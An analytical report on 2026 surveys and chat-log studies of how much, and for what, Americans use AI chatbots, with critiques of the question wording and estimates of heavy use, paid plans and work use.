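Ipsos announced "high AI engagement" in the subtitle of its press release. That fairly describes how many people had used AI, but most of them had used it very little. Epoch AI left the busiest-day result out of its April report. The report mentions "more intensive workplace use" among people with paid access, but this refers to how many of them used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes, which would include someone who asks one work question a week and nothing else.

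### Why the busiest day matters

Light users, who did one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, did no more than that on any other day. They therefore did one or two quick tasks all week if they used AI on one day, and at most fourteen if they used it on all seven. Asking about yesterday would have given weaker evidence of light use, because someone who spent Monday working with ChatGPT but didn't use AI on Tuesday would have looked like a non-user when asked on Wednesday.

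A third of AI users used AI on only one day, and about 65% used it on two or more. Because 62% were light users, the shares of light users and users on two or more days add up to 127%. At least 27% of AI users must therefore have come back to AI during the week but never done much with it.

Near-daily users made up 16% of AI users and heavy users only 6%, so even if every heavy user used AI nearly every day, about six in ten near-daily users were not heavy users.

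The wording strengthens the finding about light use but weakens the one about heavy use. The 6% had at least one heavy day, but that day may have been unusual, such as the day before a deadline. If each had only one such day, about 0.4% of adults used AI heavily on an average day. If they all used it heavily every day, 3% of adults did.

YouGov's April scale measured only how often people use AI, and 11% of adult citizens said they used it several times a day. In the March survey, 19% of adults chose "a moderate amount" or "a lot", which both imply using AI several times on their busiest day. The March figure should be higher, because more people use AI several times on their busiest day than on a normal one.

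About 62 respondents chose "a lot", which is too few to describe heavy users in any detail. If half of them had a college degree, for instance, the margin of error on that share would be about 12 percentage points. The 6% figure itself has a sampling error of about one point.

### What the scale mixes together

The three answers describe different things, so they don't form a single scale. "One or two quick tasks" is about how many tasks a person did and how long each took. "Multiple times during the day" is about how often they used AI. The last answer covers both how often they used it and how much they relied on it.

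The answer choices also overlap. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a synonym at breakfast and an actor's name at dinner has done two quick tasks and has also used AI multiple times during the day. "Multiple times" and "repeatedly" mean nearly the same thing. The phrase "throughout the day" might distinguish them, but it isn't clear whether the phrase applies to repeated use or only to reliance.

Many respondents probably went by the labels instead, judging "a lot" by their own standards. A retiree who sent eight prompts might therefore have reported heavier use than a programmer who sent thirty.

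The scale has no place for one long or weighty task. This becomes clear with four people whose busiest days were very different:

| On their busiest day, they... | Answer by number of uses | Answer by reliance |
|---|---|---|
| asked forty trivial questions, such as how many grams are in an ounce | A lot | A little |
| drafted a contract with Claude in one two-hour session | A little | A lot |
| gave an AI agent one instruction in the morning and let it work until evening | A little | A lot |
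| read the AI summaries above a dozen Google searches | A moderate amount or a lot | A little |

None of the answers properly fits the person with the contract, because the task wasn't quick but happened only once and didn't last all day. "A moderate amount" might seem the safest compromise, though its explanation doesn't match this case.

The person with the agent typed for two minutes and got a day's work done. Few people used agents in March, so this problem can't have changed the results much, but it will matter more as agents become common. The person reading search summaries could count as a moderate or even a heavy user without opening a chatbot, if they had ticked Gemini at the start.

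Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so the true share of heavy users could be above or below 6%. The 62.5% figure for "one or two quick tasks" is more reliable because that answer specifies both the number of tasks and their size, so someone who spent two hours on a contract has a good reason not to choose it.

A heavy user in this survey is therefore someone who felt they had used AI a lot on at least one day, because they kept going back to it or depended on it. They need not have spent long hours with it or used it for difficult work.

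The top answer, "a lot", also has no upper limit. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* includes an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. One of those researchers and someone who chats with Meta AI all day would both choose "a lot", although the researcher may use thousands of times as much computing power.

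### Counting messages

Epoch AI took a different approach in its questions for the late-2025 poll with Blue Rose Research. Epoch AI asked people to estimate how many messages they had sent to AI chatbots over the last seven days, across all services:

| Messages in seven days | Description in the questionnaire |
|---|---|
| 0 | – |
| 1–2 | Used it once or twice |
| 3–10 | Used it occasionally |
| 11–50 | Regular use |
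| 50+ | Heavy use |

The instructions told people to count messages rather than conversations, so someone who replied once to a chatbot's first answer had sent two.

The question doesn't measure how much people relied on AI. Asking forty trivial questions would count as regular use, and so would revising a contract over twenty rounds. Someone who gave an agent one instruction would rank near the bottom, and someone who only read AI summaries in search results could correctly answer zero.

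The threshold for the heavy group is fairly low, since fifty messages a week is only about seven a day and one long conversation can contain that many. Someone who does two quick tasks every day, with a follow-up question for each, would send 28 messages a week, which is regular use on the message scale but "a little" on the March scale. Few people can remember how many messages they sent in a week, but most can probably remember whether they used AI much on any one day.

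Another question on the same list asked how often a model had spent more than a minute thinking before it answered. Thinking time is a closer measure of how demanding a request was. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that only a small fraction of users regularly used the reasoning modes of the most capable models, which suggests that undemanding everyday use is the norm in this respect too.

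United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes a Harvard, Duke and OpenAI analysis of company records, reports that more than 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT by mid-2025 and sending about 2.5 billion messages a day. That averages about 25 messages per user per week, which counts as regular use under Epoch AI's definition. But this average covers users worldwide, and a small number of people who send hundreds of messages can raise an average far above what most people send.

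### Minutes and working hours

Time is another possible measure. Epoch AI reported that ChatGPT users spent an average of 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, up about 6% from March. Gemini users averaged about 11 minutes, more than double the March figure. Seventeen minutes a day is about two hours a week, which sounds like more than a few quick tasks. These averages have the same weakness as the message counts and also leave out people who use the chatbots in a web browser.

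The working hours that people report suggest heavier use. Harvard University runs its GenAI Adoption Tracker with researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Vanderbilt University, using a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, respondents spent 5.3% of all work hours using generative AI. That total includes the hours of people who never use it. Since 40.5% of employed respondents used it for work, the average for those users was

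$$\frac{0.053}{0.405} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13% of their own hours, if they work roughly as much as everyone else. In a 40-hour week, that is a little over five hours, or about an hour a day. The time saved was 2.1% of all work hours, which by the same calculation is about two hours a week for each user.

An average of an hour a day is hard to reconcile with one or two quick tasks, and a few extreme users can't explain it. If 6% of the people using AI for work had spent their whole 40-hour week on it, they would have added only 2.4 hours to the weekly average. The other 94% would still have needed to average about three hours each. If the light users among them spent one hour a week on AI, the moderate users would have needed to spend about seven.

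The figures more likely differ because the two surveys covered different people at different times. The March survey included retirees, students and others who used AI only at home, while the August figure covers people who used it for their jobs. Use also grew between the surveys, and Edelman found that near-daily use more than doubled. Some of the difference may also come from people overestimating their hours.

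Hours and messages can both fail to reflect how important the work people give to AI is. In its July survey of employed adults, Epoch AI asked about whole tasks. *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that for one in five workers, AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%. A worker could hand over a task like this with one quick prompt and truthfully report using AI only a little.

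### Recorded chat histories

Chat histories don't depend on people's memory or on vague labels. Epoch AI has a dataset of ChatGPT activity from 5,000 US members of YouGov's panel, covering December 2022 to December 2025. All of them used ChatGPT in 2026 and agreed to share their histories. The dataset therefore leaves out anyone who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and then quit, which makes early users look more committed than they were. It also covers only ChatGPT and ends two months before the March survey.

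Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzes a larger collection, 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 adults had between July 2025 and June 2026. That is an average of about 52 conversations per person, or one a week. OpenAI's average of 25 messages per weekly user is higher, but it covers only people who were active in a given week, while the Rutgers average includes people who went weeks without using ChatGPT. The Rutgers panel is opt-in, so its members may not be typical of ChatGPT users.

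The Rutgers figures also give a clue to how unevenly people use ChatGPT. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations. If everyone had had 52 conversations and been equally likely to bring up health in each, the chance of going the whole year without a conversation mainly about health would have been

$$(1 - 0.102)^{52} \approx 0.004$$

or less than half a percent. In fact, 51% of the people in the study had no health conversation, even counting those in which health was a secondary subject. Politics follows the same pattern. It came up in 7.8% of conversations, yet only 47% of people had even one political conversation.

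Part of the gap arises because people with an illness ask about health often while others rarely do. Differences in interest would have to be enormous to explain all of it, so it is more likely that many people had only a handful of conversations all year and a minority had hundreds.

OpenAI's own data are less useful for comparing people. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* examined a 0.1% sample of users who created accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than they did at first and had tried twice as many kinds of tasks. But someone who goes from four messages a week to six, also a 50% increase, is still a light user. The growth does suggest that a population with many newcomers will show lighter use than the same population a year later.

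OpenAI also publishes regular statistics on what people use ChatGPT for, but these come from a sample of messages. Someone who sends 200 messages a week is forty times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who sends five. The statistics therefore describe what a typical message is about, and heavy users write a disproportionately large share of the messages.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) also points out that public collections of recorded data, such as WildChat, contain snapshots rather than full histories, and that people may behave differently when they know they are being recorded. This change in behavior is less of a problem for Epoch AI's dataset because participants had the conversations before they shared them, although they may have deleted some first.

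Researchers would need survey answers and chat histories from the same people to find out what "a little" means. Voncken (2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared a short survey with ChatGPT histories that people had donated, and concluded that the two capture different parts of everyday use. But it did not match individuals' answers to their histories, so it can't show whether people who say they use ChatGPT lightly also have short histories.

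### Shallow use and concentrated use

The March result may mean that AI use in America was widespread but light. Half of adults had used AI, and most of them did very little with it even on their busiest day. The Rutgers average of one conversation a week is consistent with this.

Research on work also appears to support it, but uses the word "shallow" differently. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers about their use of generative AI for specific tasks. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" because in most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted it, which is compatible with heavy use by those who had. Another abstract of the paper notes that some people use AI for more tasks than others who do similar work, which suggests that heavy use depends on the person as well as the job.

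The other reading is that a small group accounts for much of the total. Both readings can be true because a few people can use AI heavily while the typical user does very little with it. The March survey can't show how large that group's share is, since "a lot" doesn't correspond to a specific number.

Two made-up examples show how much this matters. Both use the March shares of light, moderate and heavy users and both produce an average of about 25 messages a week, which matches the worldwide ChatGPT average from 2025:

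| | Light users (62%) | Moderate users (32%) | Heavy users (6%) | Heavy users' share of all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use is concentrated | 5 a week | 25 a week | 230 a week | 55% |
| Use is more evenly spread | 10 a week | 40 a week | 100 a week | 24% |

Heavy users send more than half of all messages in the first example and about a quarter in the second. Their share of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, could be much higher, because an agent working all day can process more text than thousands of short questions contain. Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that it did not know how much of ChatGPT's token use came from a small fraction of "power users".

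To show that use is shallow, researchers would need to measure how much the median user does with AI over more than one week, and account for how long or important the tasks are. Some people counted as light users may just have had a quiet week, or may have given AI a large piece of work in a single prompt.

To show that use is concentrated, researchers would need each person's total use, including agents and every service, and the share of all use that belongs to the top few percent. Epoch AI's recorded histories could provide that share for ChatGPT messages. If Epoch AI also asked people who share their current histories the busiest-day question, it could learn how many messages people usually mean by "a little" and "a lot".

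## What people used AI for and how they interacted with it

The busiest-day question measured how much people used AI but not what they did with it. Ipsos covered that in nine yes-or-no questions, which it put to all 1,032 AI users. Each asked whether they had ever used an AI service for one kind of task:

| Task | Examples in the questionnaire | Share of AI users who had ever done it |
|---|---|---|
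| Looking up information or getting recommendations | – | 80% |
| Writing or editing text | Emails, documents, summaries | 59% |
| Advice or learning | How-to advice, tutoring | 55% |
| Brainstorming or generating ideas | – | 53% |
| Creating or editing images | – | 44% |
| Summarizing or analyzing a long document or webpage | – | 41% |
| Technical work | Math, data analysis, programming | 37% |
| Personal reflection or chatting for fun | – | 26% |
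| Friendship or companionship | – | 10% |

The percentages add up to 405%, so the average AI user had used AI for about four of the nine tasks. Looking things up was by far the most common. Gaps of two or three points, such as the one between advice and brainstorming, could be due to chance.

The survey's tasks overlap. Someone who asks Gemini which vegetables to plant in a shady garden could answer yes to looking up information, getting advice and brainstorming. Ipsos also gave "summaries" as an example of writing and asked about summarizing separately, so someone who used AI to summarize one report could answer yes to both.

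Careless respondents can distort the companionship figure most, because it is the smallest. Ipsos kept in the sample the 25 people who claimed to subscribe to Clarity AI, a made-up service. If all of them were AI users and said yes to companionship, the share among everyone else would be just under 8%. The same 25 people could have raised the figure for looking up information by only about half a percentage point.

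### Ways of interacting

Ipsos then showed AI users a list of ways to interact with an AI service and asked them to select all they had ever used:

| Way of interacting | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Typed a question or prompt | 75% |
| Asked the AI to do a web search | 48% |
| Generated an image | 42% |
| Gave the AI a file, such as a photo or document, to analyze | 41% |
| Used AI built into another app, such as Copilot in Word | 27% |
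| Had a voice conversation | 15% |

Another 9% had used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously, and 4% chose "None of the above".

The 75% for typing a prompt is surprisingly low, since everyone in this group had used an AI service within the past week. Some of the other quarter may only have talked to a chatbot or clicked a button in Word. Others had probably only read the AI summaries above their search results, which appear when someone types a search rather than a prompt. At least a fifth of the people who answered the follow-up about Gemini had used it only through these summaries.

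Some people may also have skipped the option by mistake, since respondents tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would say yes to if asked about each one separately. Ipsos asked about images both ways, which allows a rough check. The format made little difference for images, with 44% saying yes to creating or editing them and 42% ticking image generation on the list.

The 27% for AI inside another app may be too low. The follow-up questions suggest that about 13% of AI users had used Copilot inside another Microsoft product in the past week alone, and about 13% had used Gemini inside another Google product. Unless those groups overlapped a lot, the 27% could include almost no one else, such as people who had used these features only in earlier weeks or people who had used Meta AI in WhatsApp or Instagram.

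Google's figure for voice use is much higher than the survey's 15%. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reports that 63% of people who use the Gemini app talk to it. Google's figure covers users of one app in August, while Ipsos asked American users of any AI service in March. The wording probably matters too, since few people would call a spoken request to set a timer "a voice conversation".

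### "Ever" and "in the past week"

These percentages cover what people had ever done with AI, not just what they were doing in March 2026. Someone who generated only one image, in 2023, counts the same as an illustrator who generates images every day.

This can make rare activities look common. If every AI user had a 3% chance of making an image in any given week, the share who had made at least one after a year would be

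$$1 - 0.97^{52} \approx 0.79$$

or 79%. The share can also keep rising when weekly habits stay the same, because people try more kinds of tasks over time, as OpenAI found among new ChatGPT users.

Epoch AI's late-2025 poll with Blue Rose Research asked AI users what they had used AI for at least once in the past week, and the results were much lower:

| Use | Past week, late 2025 | Ever, March 2026 |
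|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 58% | 80% |
| Writing | 32% | 59% |
| Advice | 30% | 55% |
| Technical work | 18% | 37% |
| Images | 17% | 44% |
| Reflection or chatting for fun | 16% | 26% |

Adding up the percentages shows that the average AI user in late 2025 had done 1.7 of these six things in the past week, while the average user in March had done 3.0 of them at some point.

Besides using a different time frame, the Blue Rose poll represented registered voters rather than all adults. It also used a single select-all list, which probably lowered its figures somewhat, but its categories were broader, which should have raised them. Epoch AI counted summarizing and translating as writing, brainstorming as advice, and analyzing an image as multimedia. With categories this broad, the March figures for writing and advice would have been even higher.

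Three months of growth can't explain much of the gap either, so most of it must come from people who had done something with AI before but not in the past week.

The gap between the "ever" and weekly figures is widest for images, where the "ever" figure is about two and a half times the weekly one. Many people seem to have tried making images without doing it regularly. The order of the uses hardly changes between the two polls. Looking up information, writing and advice come first, second and third in both. Images and technical work swap places, but they were only a point apart in the weekly poll.

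### Counting messages instead of people

The order changes much more when researchers use chat logs to rank uses by their share of all messages. OpenAI and economists from Harvard and Duke did this in their 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They analyzed 1.58 million messages that adults with consumer accounts sent between May 2024 and July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of use in a year, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports, but practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, was still more common.

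OpenAI has continued this work in a data series called Signals. Version 3.0, published on 26 October 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026. A language model sorts a million messages a month into topics, using the same instructions as the 2025 study. The newest figures come from Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, except the one for looking up information, which comes from Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*:

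| Use | Rank by people who ever did it | Rank by people who did it in the past week | Share of ChatGPT messages, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up information | 1 | 1 | about 20% |
| Writing | 2 | 2 | 21.4% |
| Advice | 3 | 3 | 28.1% |
| Images | 4 | 5 | 8.8% |
| Technical work | 5 | 4 | 4.6% |

Advice moves from third place to first. Looking up information falls from a commanding lead to about level with writing.

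Epoch AI suggests that practical guidance takes more messages per session because people ask follow-up questions. Someone who wants to know when the post office closes needs one message, while someone learning to fix a leaking tap may send ten. A use's share of messages depends on how many people do it and on how many messages each of them sends. If ChatGPT's users in September resembled the AI users in the late-2025 poll, then the average person asking for advice would have to send

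$$\frac{28.1 / 30}{20 / 58} \approx 2.7$$

times as many messages about it as the average person looking things up sends for that purpose. That is believable, but the calculation combines an American poll covering all AI services with worldwide data on ChatGPT, so it is only a rough guide.

Follow-up questions are probably only part of the explanation. A person who asks ChatGPT how to get red wine out of wool may think of this as looking something up, while OpenAI's classifier would probably label it practical guidance. People can also look things up by reading the AI summary above Google's search results, without messaging a chatbot. A poll could count them as information-seekers, but those searches wouldn't appear in OpenAI's logs.

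### How the message ranking has changed

The share of messages in each category also changes over time. In July 2024, writing was the largest category, at 34.1%, and practical guidance was second, at 26.1%. Practical guidance has been the largest in every month since March 2025. Requests for images and other media grew from 2.0% to 8.8%, while technical help fell from 13.5% to 4.6%.

The smaller share doesn't mean that people stopped using AI for technical work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, so it no longer counts programmers who move from ChatGPT to Codex. The number of technical requests can also hold steady or grow while their share falls. If the total number of messages about tripled over those 27 months, people sent about as many technical requests at the end as at the beginning. Epoch AI reports that the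 number of weekly ChatGPT users nearly doubled between January and August 2025, so a tripling of messages is quite possible.

The 24% for information-seeking in 2025 and the 20% in September 2026 come from different data series, so the difference shouldn't be read as a decline. OpenAI raised its monthly sample from 300,000 to a million messages for version 3.0 and recalculated the earlier months, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. Within the new series, information-seeking has grown, though by less than the earlier data suggested.

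The ranking also differs between services. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbots, classified 34.2% of ChatGPT messages as information-seeking, compared with 38.3% for Gemini and 63.3% for Perplexity. Writing made up only about 11% of messages on ChatGPT and Gemini. Users had chosen to share these conversations publicly, which may explain why writing is so much rarer than in OpenAI's data, since few people would publish a chat about a cover letter.

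In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analyzed 14.7 million interactions from Google's logs over two weeks in April 2026, mostly to see which jobs and daily activities they related to. More than 86% of conversational use was outside work. The largest categories were socializing, relaxing and leisure, at 26.4%, and education, at 20.7%, according to PPC Land.

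Coyle (2026) writes in *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* that, among American users, government services and civic obligations came up nearly 20 times as often in AI conversations as in official data on how people spend their time. Coyle, who advised the project, thinks AI could save people time on this sort of paperwork. The nine tasks in the March survey would not reveal such a pattern, because someone getting help with a tax form might answer yes to advice, writing or looking up information.

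The Google study also leaves out AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. The March survey probably counted many people whose only use of AI was reading those summaries, so the two sources differ in which uses they cover as well as in what they count.

### Why surveys and chat logs disagree

Even within one set of logs, counting people gives very different results from counting conversations. In the Rutgers collection, health was the main subject of a tenth of conversations, but it came up at least once for about half of the people. The share of conversations is better for judging how ChatGPT's computing power is used, while the share of people is better for judging how many people ChatGPT might affect.

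The classification method can matter as much. The share of conversations about health rose from 10.2% to 22% when Rutgers University used a classifier to check every conversation for health content, including emotional support.

Bick and colleagues compared estimates of how people use AI at work from their national survey with estimates from chat logs. They found that the two methods gave systematically different results, mainly because the chat-log method assigned too many conversations to basic, generic tasks. For example, a nurse might paste in a care plan and ask ChatGPT to make it clearer. A classifier that sees only the text could label this as editing a document, which people do in hundreds of occupations. In a survey, the nurse would say that AI had helped with planning a patient's care.

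The March task list has a similar weakness, since "writing or editing text" covers both a birthday message and a legal brief. Surveys also rely on memory. Logs don't, but they usually cover one company's products and can't show what share of the population does something. A survey about the past week is better for estimating how many Americans use AI for a given purpose, while logs are better for determining what most AI use consists of.

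### Do quick lookups explain light use?

Looking something up was the most common use of AI in both polls, and it is usually a quick task. This may explain why 62% of AI users did no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. The late-2025 poll is consistent with this explanation, because people who use AI for fewer than two kinds of things in a week probably don't rely on it all day.

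The published totals can't be used to test this, because Ipsos reports the answers to each question separately. They do show that some light users have done more with AI than look things up. Since 59% of AI users had used AI for writing and 62% were light users, at least 21% of AI users, or a third of light users, were both. Some of them may still have only looked things up in the week of the survey.

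Looking something up can be a small task, like asking for a film's release date, or a large one, like spending an evening comparing treatments for a relative's cancer. Writing can also be quick, like asking Copilot to make one email more polite.

Epoch AI could test this better by using the individual answers to compare light, moderate and heavy users on each of the nine tasks. If people who had only looked things up were much more likely to be light users than people who had also used AI for writing or technical work, the kind of task would probably be part of the explanation. But the task questions cover any time in the past, so even this comparison couldn't show what people did on their busiest day. Ipsos would have to ask them what they used AI for on that day.

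## Free tools, paid subscriptions and use at work

At least half of the AI users in March reported no paid plan for any of the major AI services. Ipsos asked about paid plans in all 2,021 interviews, including those with people who had not used AI that week:

| Service | They pay for it | Employer or school pays | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 4% | 3% | 6% |
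| Google Gemini | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Claude | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Grok | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Perplexity | less than 0.5% | 1% | 4% |

About a quarter of the sample (490 people) reported a paid plan for at least one of these services. Even if all of them had used AI in the past week, 542 of the 1,032 AI users would have had no paid plan.

Copilot leads the table largely because people get it along with other software. The question counted Copilot "as part of Microsoft 365", the subscription that includes Word and Excel. About 15% of adults had a paid Copilot plan, but only 11% had used any version of Copilot in the past week, so at least a quarter of the people with a plan had not used it that week. By contrast, 31% of adults used ChatGPT but only 7% had a paid plan, so at least roughly three-quarters of its users were on the free version.

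The figures for Claude, Grok and Perplexity are too small to trust. Only 44 people reported a Claude plan, 39 a Grok plan and 32 a Perplexity plan, and 25 claimed a plan for Clarity AI, the invented service. If those 25 also claimed plans for the other three, they would make up more than half of the reported subscribers to each.

### Confusion about plans

Many people with a paid plan didn't know which one they had. Of the 165 people with a ChatGPT plan, 33% said it was Plus, 25% Pro and 10% Go, while 30% were not sure. If the answers were right, about 2% of American adults, or more than five million people, would have had Pro, the most expensive of the three, and there would have been three Pro subscribers for every four Plus subscribers.

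That is hard to believe, especially since only 2% of the 122 people with a Gemini plan said they had Ultra, Google's most expensive one. The name "Pro" probably confused some respondents. Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all use it for a mid-priced plan, so someone who knows only that they have "the paid one" might well choose it. The list also had no business version of ChatGPT, so people whose employer provided one had no matching answer. Careless answers could explain some of the rest, because 25% of 165 is only about 41 people.

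The Copilot answers have a similar problem. About six in ten people with a Copilot plan said they had Microsoft 365 Premium or Personal, which Microsoft sells to individuals, although an employer or school paid for about two-thirds of the Copilot plans. Fifty-five percent didn't know whether the plan was billed monthly or annually, which is unsurprising when someone else pays.

Ipsos also asked how much people paid, but did not publish the results because too few people answered about any one service. The survey is therefore more useful for finding out whether people had paid access than which plan they had or how much it cost.

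### How often people met usage limits

AI companies limit how much people can do on a plan, and free plans usually have the tightest limits. Someone who reaches a limit may have to wait, get a weaker model or see an offer to upgrade. The 1,032 AI users said how often this happened to them:

| What happened | Daily | Weekly | Once or twice a month | Never | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They had to wait before sending more messages | 6% | 8% | 20% | 52% | 13% |
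| The service switched them to a less capable or slower AI | 3% | 5% | 10% | 57% | 25% |
| They saw a prompt to upgrade to a paid plan | 9% | 9% | 21% | 48% | 12% |
| They met another limit | 5% | 8% | 13% | 53% | 20% |

About half of AI users never had to wait, which is consistent with how little most of them did with AI. Upgrade prompts were the most common experience, and 18% of AI users saw one at least weekly.

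The 6% who said they had to wait every day seems too high. Near-daily users made up only 16% of AI users, so more than a third of them would have had to reach a message limit each day, yet most weren't heavy users even on their busiest day. Some respondents may have counted the few seconds a chatbot takes to finish its answer, when they also can't send another message.

Respondents' answers were most uncertain about being switched to a weaker model, presumably because people often can't tell which model they are using. The share who were switched could be well above the 18% who noticed.

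These results combine people on paid and free plans, so they don't show how often people on free plans reached a limit. Epoch AI could find out by splitting the individual answers by type of access.

### Who paid for AI used at work

Of the 373 people who had used AI for work, 33% had used a service that their employer paid for or provided, and another 11% had used both an employer's service and a personal one. In total, 44% had used an employer's service.

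Half answered, "No, I used my own personal subscription, or I used it without a subscription." This answer combines people who paid for their own subscription with people who used free tools, so it doesn't show that half relied on free tools.

Epoch AI improved its question in July by asking whether people had a free plan, an employer-provided subscription, a personal paid subscription or both kinds of subscription for each service they used for work. Epoch AI (2026) used the answers of 469 workers to compare who pays in different occupations. In October, Epoch AI replaced the separate questions about each service with one overall question, so comparisons between the three surveys will be rough.

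### Work use and personal use

Among the 719 employed AI users, 46% had used AI mostly for personal purposes in the past week, 26% mostly for work and 25% about equally for both. The last two groups, which together make up 51%, are work-oriented users.

The title of Epoch AI's April report includes the claim that "half of employed AI users now use it for work". This figure excludes people who used AI mostly for personal purposes but also did some work with it.

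We can roughly estimate these groups as shares of all workers by using a later survey. Ipsos screened 1,747 adults from the same panel in July, and 1,106 (63%) were employed. If that share also held in March, about 1,280 of the 2,021 respondents had jobs. The 719 employed AI users would then be about 56% of workers, and the 373 work-oriented users about 29%.

Gallup, a polling company that surveys employees every quarter, gives a similar picture. Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports on 23,717 employees whom it surveyed on 4–19 February. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, covers the second quarter, and Gallup has since added figures for August:

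| How often employees used AI in their job | February 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Daily | 13% | 15% | 16% |

Gallup's February survey found that half of all employees used AI at work, including people who used it only three times in a year. Epoch AI's March survey found that half of employed people who had used AI in the past week were work-oriented. These figures are hardly comparable because they are shares of different groups. The estimate that 29% of all workers were work-oriented is closer to the 28% who told Gallup that they used AI at least a few times a week.

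In the July survey, 469 of 1,103 workers, or 43%, had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. As expected for a weekly measure, this also falls between Gallup's share using AI several times a week and its share using it several times a year.

Gallup found that daily use at work rose three points among workers between February and August, while Edelman found that near-daily use among all adults rose 11 points between March and August. Since about 63% of adults have jobs, Gallup's rise amounts to about 2% of all adults, less than a fifth of the increase Edelman found. Some people who already used AI every workday may have started using it on weekends too, which would raise Edelman's figure but not Gallup's. Otherwise, most of the growth must have come from personal use or from people starting to count AI they had overlooked.

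*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the share of employed adults using generative AI for work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026 in Harvard's tracker. By August it had fallen to 40.5%, and the share of work hours spent using AI had also fallen. Summer vacations may explain part of the drop.

### Free-tier users and subscribers

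The largest difference in the April report is by type of access. Among employed AI users, 38% of those on free tiers were work-oriented, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those with a subscription from their employer.

In the survey, 38% of free-tier users were work-oriented. Epoch AI's report doesn't give the share of employed AI users who were on free tiers. The web address of a CoinGeek (2026) story wrongly gives 38% as the share of users relying on free tools.

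The published figures do set limits on it. Let $f$, $s$ and $e$ be the shares of employed AI users who were on free tiers, paid for themselves and had employer-paid access. If these groups cover everyone, they must average out to the 51% who were work-oriented:

$$0.38f + 0.58s + 0.76e = 0.51, \qquad f + s + e = 1$$

The free-tier share ranges from 35%, if nobody had access through an employer ($e = 0$), to 66%, if nobody paid for themselves ($s = 0$). Multiplying each by 0.38 and dividing by 0.51 gives a free-tier share of work-oriented users between 26% and 49%.

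The answer about who paid for AI at work is ambiguous, but free-tier users probably made up less than half of work-oriented users. They could have made up half only if almost nobody with a job paid for their own subscription, and some people clearly did. Rounding and sampling error make this estimate uncertain by a few percentage points.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences between the three groups. The main concern is the self-payers, because the survey may not have included many of them. If there were 100, the margin of error on their 58% would be about 10 points, but they would still be distinguishable from the other two groups.

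The subscription question offered "employer or school" as a single answer, so the employer-paid group could include, for example, a part-time waiter with a Gemini plan from a university. The answers also depended on people knowing what access they had, and between 4% and 8% of adults were unsure for each service.

### Why subscribers use AI more for work

Epoch AI says it is unclear whether employers or workers are causing the pattern. Employers could be the cause. When a company buys licenses, its staff get a tool they are allowed to use with company documents, and managers may expect them to use it. Kemp notes that Gallup has found employee adoption closely tied to how well an organization integrates AI and whether managers support it.

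But buying the tools is not enough. In February, 41% of employees told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI. By the estimates above, only about 13% of workers in early March (44% of 29%) were work-oriented users who used an employer's service. An organization can adopt AI without giving everyone a license, and the 13% leaves out some mostly personal users who also had access through work, but the gap is still wide.

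The best test would be for a company to give licenses to a random half of its staff and compare how much each half uses AI for work a few months later. A company that introduces licenses one department at a time could provide weaker evidence, as long as it doesn't start with the most enthusiastic departments.

Workers who already use AI may instead look for better tools. Someone who keeps reaching the message limit while preparing a report may buy a subscription or ask their employer for one. The best evidence for this is that people who paid for their own subscriptions were 20 points more likely than free-tier users to be work-oriented, even though their employers had not bought them anything.

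Gallup's quarterly figures also suggest that workers adopted AI before their employers did. In the quarter to February, the share of employees using AI rose by four points, from 46% to 50%, while the share whose organization had integrated it rose by three. In the next quarter, organizational adoption rose by six points and individual use by only two. Individual use then rose by only one more point by August. Companies may have been catching up with their staff. If the new tools were just taking more than a few months to change what people do, individual use should have accelerated by August.

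Interviewing the same people several times would help show whether they subscribed before or after they began using AI heavily for work. If most subscribers were already using it heavily for work when they subscribed, the subscription can't have started that use. Ipsos could do these repeat interviews fairly easily because its panel members answer many surveys.

A third possibility is that the kind of job explains both. An accountant is more likely than a roofer to get Microsoft 365 from an employer and to have work that a chatbot can help with. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that employees who use AI at work were more likely to hold good jobs already, which fits this explanation.

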